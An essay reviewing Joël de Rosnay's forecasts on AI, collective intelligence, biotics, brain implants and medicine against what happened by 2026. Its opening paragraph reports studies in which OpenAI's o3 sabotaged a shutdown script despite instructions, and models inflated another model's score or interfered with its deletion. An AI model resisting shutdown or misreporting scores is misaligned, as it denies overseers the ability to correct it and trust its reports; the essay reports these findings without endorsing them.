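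AI models have also refused instructions, mostly when acting alone. Palisade Research reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to switch it off in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In 2026, researchers at the University of California gave models tasks in which honest work would lead to another model's deletion. Some of the models inflated the other's score or interfered with the shutdown. This is nearer to solidarity among agents, but the models did not negotiate or reach any agreement with each other. De Rosnay was right that agents could coordinate and could resist constraints. But none of the three tests showed agents belonging to different people jointly rejecting what those people want, as he had described.

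### Hyperhumanism against Hawking and Gates

By 2015 de Rosnay was writing about AI as a whole. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, said the following month that he too was concerned about superintelligence. In an essay for the opinion site L'Obs Le Plus, de Rosnay (2015) replied that they were wrong to compare machines that improve exponentially with a brain that changes slowly. He argued that they should have considered the brain together with the machines connected to it, because that combination also grows exponentially.

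He repeated the argument around 2017 in The Agility Effect, a magazine published by the engineering company VINCI Energies, and likened the two men to Thomas Malthus, the economist who expected population to outrun food. The comparison is of limited help because farmers refuted Malthus by producing measurably more food, while de Rosnay offers no measure of the connected brain. Hawking worried that humans would not stay in charge of machines. If the combination of the two improves only because the machines do, its growth gives no reason to think that humans will stay in charge.

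De Rosnay's disagreement with Gates is smaller than he made it sound, because both men expected benefits under certain conditions. Gates had said that machines doing many jobs should be a good thing if people managed it well, and that his concern was about what would come some decades later.

De Rosnay's alternative to domination by machines is hyperhumanism, his hope that AI will make people more cooperative and humane. He contrasts it with transhumanism, the project of enhancing individuals by technology. He calls transhumanism elitist because only the rich could afford the enhancements, egotistical because whatever comes from nature must return to it, and narcissistic because pursuing immortality would set old and young against each other over resources. He argues that people joined in a larger whole could become more fully themselves, just as a liver cell works better inside a body than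 in a laboratory dish. But people might not want to be in a cell's position, because the cells of a body share nearly all their genes and have no plans of their own, and the body routinely kills the ones it does not need.

The mechanism he proposes is augmented collective intelligence, in which people linked by networks and AI think better together. He told Logean in 2017 that it would develop over the coming decades and open up parts of the brain that competition and selfishness inhibit. The general idea is older. In INTLEKT's *Artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Pierre Lévy describes his own book from almost thirty years earlier as the first on digital collective intelligence.

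It is too early to judge a forecast for "the coming decades", but some early evidence supports him. Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain and reported in 2024 that groups preferred its summaries of their common ground to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. This evidence is mixed, because it suggests that AI can replace a colleague as well as help colleagues cooperate.

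De Rosnay claimed that AI would leave people more time for generosity and solidarity. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI chatbots. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, and most of them spent it on other work.

### A forecast with a condition

The 2015 essay opens with a summary, perhaps written by an editor, which says that AI will open new dimensions of the brain as long as humans can ensure worldwide control of it. In the essay itself, de Rosnay instead asks for a "synergetic relationship" between AI and interconnected human brains.

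De Rosnay's forecast is conditional, so it can be tested only if people gain worldwide control of AI. Without that control, neither good nor bad results would show whether he was right. He also never defined control, so a defender could explain any bad outcome by saying that control must have been missing. The version in the body of the essay is even harder to test, because its condition, a synergy between brains and AI, is nearly the same as the result he predicts.

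As of December 2026, nobody has met the condition of worldwide control, because no international body can inspect or stop AI systems across the world. The European Union can restrict and fine AI companies under its AI Act, but only for what they do in its market. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, largely leaves out national security. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can inspect or stop an AI system.

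De Rosnay has also dropped the condition. "No, artificial intelligence will not make people the slaves of machines," he says in the notice for a Brussels lecture, Flagey's *What will humanity be like tomorrow?*. The prediction has held so far, but it has no date, and Hawking and Gates did not expect disaster by 2026 either.

His caution about the technology itself became outdated sooner. In the essay, de Rosnay said that AI was still undeveloped, that Moore's law did not apply to it, and that algorithms were far from intuitive. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown much faster, by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to the research group Epoch AI. In March 2016, less than a year after the essay, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol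 with moves that professional players called creative.

### Doctors and secretaries

Logean asked de Rosnay whether doctors should fear for their profession, given that IBM's Watson program could make a diagnosis in seconds. "Absolutely not," he replied. He said doctors who used AI for diagnosis and for searching the scientific literature would become "augmented doctors". They would have a full view of the patient's file minutes before the consultation, which would leave them more time for human contact.

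Watson was a poor example, because the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already shelved its Watson project after spending 62 million dollars, and IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022. But de Rosnay's forecast has held up well, and he judged this better than Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025.

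AI has replaced some of doctors' work, however. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. A trial with more than 100,000 women used AI to decide which scans needed only one reader, and this cut the reading work by 44 per cent while finding more cancers. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor.

The evidence on augmentation is mostly favourable. At six American health systems, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 52 to 39 per cent after a month with software that writes up consultations, though the study had no comparison group. But Polish researchers found that after four clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the clinics' experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28 per cent before.

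He was less accurate about secretaries. When Casalegno raised the fear that machines would replace people, de Rosnay said that a good secretary does everything an agent does and offers a far richer human relationship. If agents did the routine work, he thought, she could spend her time on more rewarding tasks that need real human contact. This may describe many of the assistants who kept their jobs. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020, from federal data, that the United States had lost more than 1.6 million secretarial and administrative jobs since 2000, almost 40 per cent of the total. The jobs disappeared as managers began to type their own letters and keep their own calendars. They used the kind of passive software that de Rosnay expected agents to improve on, and intelligent agents had little to do with the losses.

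He later made a safer forecast about employment, telling The Agility Effect that robots would destroy jobs in some areas and create them in others, which is almost bound to be true. He also thought a robot tax was worth pursuing, and mentioned a European proposal to make robots "electronic persons" with rights and obligations. The European Parliament had asked for a study of that status in February 2017, but rejected a robot tax in the same vote. The 2024 AI Act contains neither idea.

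### "Auxiliary intelligence"

De Rosnay's last known statement on AI dates from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. He told Dubois Damien, in *Le Supply Chain Management à l'épreuve de la crise sanitaire mondiale*, that he now preferred the term "auxiliary intelligence", because AI is a tool for coping with complexity. This was very different from the virtual beings of 1998. He said that such tools could save time by searching existing medicines for one that worked against the virus. BenevolentAI had already used its software in February 2020 to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, and a large British trial later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13 per cent. He added that people should listen to scientists and whistleblowers before turning to AI for warnings of the next epidemic.

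There are no known comments by de Rosnay on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, or on the agents that followed it. The newest English article he lists on his website is still the 2015 essay.

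## What did he expect from joining biology to computing, and what happened?

De Rosnay wrote about biotics, the field that combines biology and computing, long before he wrote about software agents. He told Logean that the word dated from 1982, but *Articles publiés de 1981 à 1995 sur la Biotique*, a list of his papers on the subject, dates it to 1981. The list is right, since he used the word in the title of a magazine article in May 1981. In *The convergence of biology and computers*, he divides the field into bioelectronics, which handles continuous signals such as those of nerves, and molecular electronics, which handles digital ones.

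Most of de Rosnay's early forecasts about biotics, the joining of biology and computing, are in a chapter he wrote for the *Biotechnology Handbook* (1984). He placed biotics at the heart of biotechnology "for the next 50 years", so his broadest forecast runs until 2034. The dates for several narrower forecasts have already passed.

### Computers made of molecules

A computer chip consists of a very large number of switches, called transistors, joined by wires. De Rosnay expected molecules to do the same work and set out the steps in order. Chemists would first need a molecule that could flip between two states and show which one it was in. Arrays of these switches would form a memory, and chains of carbon atoms would serve as wires. The parts would then assemble themselves, as the parts of a virus do, into three-dimensional circuits, because nobody could place so many molecules one by one.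 Finally, the system would have to find and replace its own faulty parts.

He wrote that such devices could bring a significant breakthrough for computers in the next thirty years, that is, by 2014. Elsewhere in the chapter he was bolder, placing the end of the transistor era and the start of the molecular era in the 1980s. He took the idea from workshops in Washington, which he cited, and added the timetable, which was wrong. In 2009 the American physicist Mark Reed and South Korean colleagues made a transistor from a single benzene molecule, but no manufacturer builds processors that way.

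Silicon kept its place largely because it went on improving. Gouzènes (2005), a director at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, described how forty years of continuous shrinking had brought ordinary transistors down to the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), when small size was supposed to be one of the molecules' great advantages. Boudenot (2008), in *Du transistor aux nanotubes*, listed molecular electronics among exploratory ideas for going beyond standard silicon technology, and Brillouet (2010) expected research at this scale to improve conventional circuits first. Engineers also struggle to attach metal contacts to billions of molecules in exactly the same way. De Rosnay had foreseen this problem, warning that a single chemical link could affect a whole circuit.

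By the time he wrote *From Molecular Biology to Biotics* (de Rosnay, 2001), he had added DNA computers to his forecasts. Leonard Adleman, an American computer scientist, had shown in 1994 how one could work by using DNA to find a route that visited each of seven towns once. He gave every town its own short DNA sequence and made linking strands for the permitted roads. In a test tube, the strands joined at random to form an enormous number of routes at once. Adleman then removed the routes that had the wrong start, end or length, or that missed a town. The remaining strands encoded the answer.

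De Rosnay thought an automated version would solve highly complex problems in record time. But a method that tries every route at once needs vastly more DNA for each town added. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that a problem with 200 towns would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

Researchers have since used DNA for more modest computing tasks. In September 2025 a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology reported a mixture of DNA strands that learned from examples to sort simple patterns, though each calculation takes hours. Work with living cells has gone a little further commercially. De Rosnay reported a 1999 experiment in which the physicist William Ditto did arithmetic with two leech neurons linked to a personal computer. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling, for about 35,000 dollars, a machine in which human neurons grow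 on a silicon chip. It is a research instrument and is not practical for running ordinary software.

His forecasts about programming cells were much more accurate. In the *Biotechnology Handbook* he expected libraries of ready-made DNA sequences that biologists would call up like subroutines, followed by a "molecular programming language". MIT opened a public registry of standard biological parts in 2003. In 2016 researchers at MIT and Boston University presented Cello, a program that turns a circuit description written in a chip-design language into a DNA sequence for bacteria. Of the 60 circuits they built, 45 worked correctly in every state. De Rosnay was too cautious in doubting that biologists would ever have anything as sophisticated as the computer languages FORTRAN or BASIC.

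### Enzymes, sensors and designed proteins

De Rosnay described enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, as tiny machines that people could put to work on artificial surfaces. A portable DNA reader that the British company Oxford Nanopore released in 2014 closely fits this description. In the reader, an enzyme feeds a strand of DNA through a protein pore, and an electronic chip identifies the DNA's letters from changes in the current through the pore. De Rosnay did not foresee this device and gave no date, but his general idea was sound.

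The glucose sensors that many people with diabetes wear also combine biology and electronics. An enzyme on a thin electrode under the skin reacts with glucose and produces a small current, which a phone turns into a reading. In 2001 de Rosnay forecast that plastic chips containing biological material would continuously monitor the body. American regulators had already approved a continuous glucose monitor in 1999, so he deserves credit only for expecting such sensors to spread.

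Biochips were also on sale by 2001. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, describes them as thousands of microscopic spots of DNA or protein arranged in a fixed order on glass or silicon. A sample sticks to the spots that match it, showing which sequences it contains. Companies have since used such chips to test the DNA of tens of millions of customers. De Rosnay had similar hopes for quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, and expected them to give cheap blood tests for several viruses at once. Consumers now use quantum dots mainly in televisions.

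His best forecast in this group concerns proteins. In 1984 he wrote that computer graphics would let biologists and chemists design "at will" any three-dimensional structure to perform a chosen function. In 2003 the American biochemist David Baker designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on a protein from Baker's institute in 2022. "At will" is too strong, because many designs fail in the laboratory. De Rosnay's 2001 remarks on computer-aided drug design were much safer, because chemists had already used the method to develop HIV drugs.

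In the chapter, de Rosnay predicted that within ten years cattle breeders would adopt cloning and laboratories would mass-produce cloned animals. A Texas company produced calves from cloned embryos in the late 1980s, but the business did not last, and laboratories continued to breed mice rather than clone them.

### Reading the brain

At the end of the chapter, de Rosnay wrote that the next fifty years would "perhaps" lead to a symbiotic man whose nervous system was connected directly to miniature computers. This person could consult any giant memory from anywhere on Earth or communicate directly with anyone else. De Rosnay also asked whether people should want this, given how badly they already managed their own brains and their dealings with others.

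By 2001 he could point to experiments in which a rat had operated a mechanical arm with signals from its brain, and a monkey at Duke University had moved one a thousand kilometres away over the internet. He called these the first steps towards devices that could play a major role in treating paralysis. He was soon proved right when, in 2004, a paralysed American man used an implant from the BrainGate research group to move a cursor.

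These implants detect which movements a patient intends to make. A neuron produces a small electrical pulse when it fires, and a nearby electrode can record that pulse. While the patient imagines moving a hand, software learns which patterns of pulses go with which movement. It then turns those patterns into commands for a computer. In the system made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, a surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying the electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to a device set in the skull.

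Brain-computer implants are still rare. The Debrief reported in 2025 that fewer than 100 people in the world had one, not counting older devices such as hearing implants. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, London surgeons operated on seven people between October and December that year. By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than thirty participants, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and American regulators had allowed its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The regulators have not approved the implant itself, and it does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

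Neuralink gets most of the attention, but Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) described it as far behind companies that entered the field earlier. Some of the most impressive results come from universities. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS could speak through a computer that decoded the words he was trying to say with 97 per cent accuracy.

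A person who searches the web through one of these implants already comes close to fulfilling part of the 1984 forecast, eight years before its deadline. Almost everyone else searches with a phone. The other part of the forecast, direct communication between brains, has only been demonstrated crudely in laboratories.

De Rosnay also gave implants a place in the cybionte, his planetary organism. In *The convergence of biology and computers* he borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who imagined tying threads between buttons at random. Once there is about one thread for every two buttons, a giant cluster suddenly forms. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links. He thought that with 2 billion users and 800 million host computers, a new form of life would probably emerge and gradually become conscious of itself. The internet passed both figures around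 2010 and 2011, and nobody has detected such a life form. Kauffman's model describes when a network becomes connected, and connection alone is no reason to expect consciousness.

### Sending signals in, and loading skills

In March 2011 de Rosnay said that the greatest risk came from information going the other way, from the outside world back to the brain. He thought outsiders could change how a person's brain worked without that person knowing, for example by triggering hormones that caused a feeling of pleasure during a business negotiation or an interrogation. He added that secret services dreamed of doing this and were said to be working on it.

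Doctors were sending signals into the nervous system long before they could read much from it. Hearing implants stimulate the auditory nerve, and surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease with electrodes deep in the brain since the 1980s. Deep brain stimulation has made some patients manic, so de Rosnay was right that it can alter mood. But it requires surgery, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used it secretly on a negotiator or a prisoner.

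Newer devices send more information into the nervous system. De Rosnay's 2001 list of implants included an artificial retina, which was one of the few items not yet on sale. In a European trial published in October 2025, surgeons placed a chip two millimetres wide under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sends the chip an infrared image, and the chip stimulates the remaining retinal cells. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read clearly smaller letters than before. At the University of Pittsburgh, researchers stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic hand gripped something, and he completed tasks in about half the time he needed without the stimulation.

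All these implants deliver simple sensations, which is far less ambitious than what de Rosnay forecast. In 2017 he told Logean that it would "soon" be possible to implant probes and processors in neurons and to reprogram parts of the brain from outside. With the help of AI, people could then instantly learn to perform complex tasks, as if they had downloaded an app.

Nine years later, nobody can do this. Neuralink's electrodes sit among the neurons, not inside them. The company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor with his mind, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. According to The Debrief, he has also used the implant to learn Japanese, but he uses it to operate a computer and has to study the language like anyone else.

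Loading a skill would be a different problem, because the brain appears to store a skill in the strengths of connections among very large numbers of neurons, in a pattern that differs from person to person. Scientists don't know which connections hold a given skill, and an electrode can make neurons fire but can't set the connections between them to chosen strengths. The nearest human experiment, published in 2018, involved eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Researchers recorded the brain activity that accompanied successful memories and played a version of it back while the patients tried to remember pictures. The patients' short-term recall improved by about a third. The stimulation strengthened memories they were already forming and didn't add anything they hadn't seen.

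Experiments on animals have gone further, thanks to optogenetics, a technique for switching individual nerve cells in a living brain on or off. Scientists first give the cells a gene that makes them respond to light. The Irish Times reported in *Trio awarded Nobel Prize in medicine for research on mysteries of brain* (2026) that Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel had won the prize for the technique. In 2013 a team at MIT used it to reactivate a mouse's memory of one box while giving the mouse a shock in another. The mouse later froze in the first box, where nothing bad had happened to it. The team had created a false fear from an existing memory, which is still a very long way from creating a skill.

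De Rosnay was right that devices can read signals from the brain and send signals into it. He gave no date for his claim about skills beyond "soon", and no human trial is close to testing it.

### Dashboards, genomes and a Nobel Prize

He also based a forecast about medicine on the sensors he expected people to wear. De Rosnay (2014), in *From Selfie to Healthfie*, proposed that people would collect readings from inside their bodies in a personal health dashboard and send them to their doctor, who would become a "life advisor". Three years later he told Logean that medicine would then rest mainly on measurable prevention instead of treatment.

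The dashboard arrived at once because companies were already building it. Apple had announced its Health app in June 2014 and released it eleven days after his article appeared. Watches can now record a heart trace and check for signs of sleep apnoea. Some of the sensors he mentioned did less well. Google, for example, abandoned its glucose-measuring contact lens in 2018. He had also complained that France had failed for twenty years to introduce an electronic patient record while technology companies moved much faster. But Microsoft closed its HealthVault service in 2019, and the French state opened a personal health record for nearly everyone in 2022.

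Prevention has not replaced treatment. Before the pandemic, rich countries spent only about 3 per cent of their health budgets on it, and the share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 mainly because of Covid testing and vaccination. Measuring the body does not reliably make people healthier either. A large review in 2022 found that activity trackers led people to walk about 1,800 more steps a day, but in an American trial of 471 overweight adults, those given a tracker lost less weight over two years than those without one. Some of the most effective recent prevention comes from treatment. The obesity drug semaglutide cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent in a trial of patients with heart disease.

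His remaining health forecasts come from an interview that Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, published for its fortieth anniversary, probably in 2011. He said anyone would be able to get a map of their genome for 1,000 dollars in 2015. The American company Veritas Genetics announced one at 999 dollars that autumn. His forecast was definite, dated and correct, although the price had been an official American research target since 2004. He also warned that people would need medical advice to understand the results. In 2013 American regulators ordered the testing company 23andMe to stop selling its health reports, partly because they feared that customers would act on wrong or misunderstood results.

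He expected regenerative medicine, which repairs the body with new cells, to be one of the keys to the following 20 to 30 years. That period has at least five years left, and the early signs are good. In a trial published in 2025, ten of twelve people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from stem cells, though they had to take drugs to prevent rejection.

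In the same interview he named epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence unchanged, as a field that could win a Nobel Prize in the coming decades. He thought diet, exercise, sleep and stress affected health by switching genes on and off, so people could prevent disease and slow their own ageing. Some of his evidence was poor. He said adding black pepper to turmeric multiplied their effects by 1,000. The usual source for this idea, a small 1998 study, found that pepper raised the amount of turmeric's main compound reaching the blood about twentyfold.

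No Nobel Prize has yet gone to epigenetics by name. In 2026 the medicine prize went to optogenetics (Nobel Assembly, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026) and the chemistry prize to work on mirror-image molecules (ABC News, *Nobel Prize in chemistry awarded for research solving 'mirror image' mystery*, 2026). On a generous reading, the 2012 medicine prize might count. John Gurdon and Shinya Yamanaka won it for showing that mature cells can return to an embryonic state, which depends on changing which genes are active. But de Rosnay listed reprogrammed cells separately, as another advance. David Allis and Michael Grunstein, two leading candidates for an epigenetics prize, died in 2023 and 2024, and the Nobel rules exclude the dead. De Rosnay said only that the field could win within an unstated number of decades, so his forecast can hardly be proved wrong.
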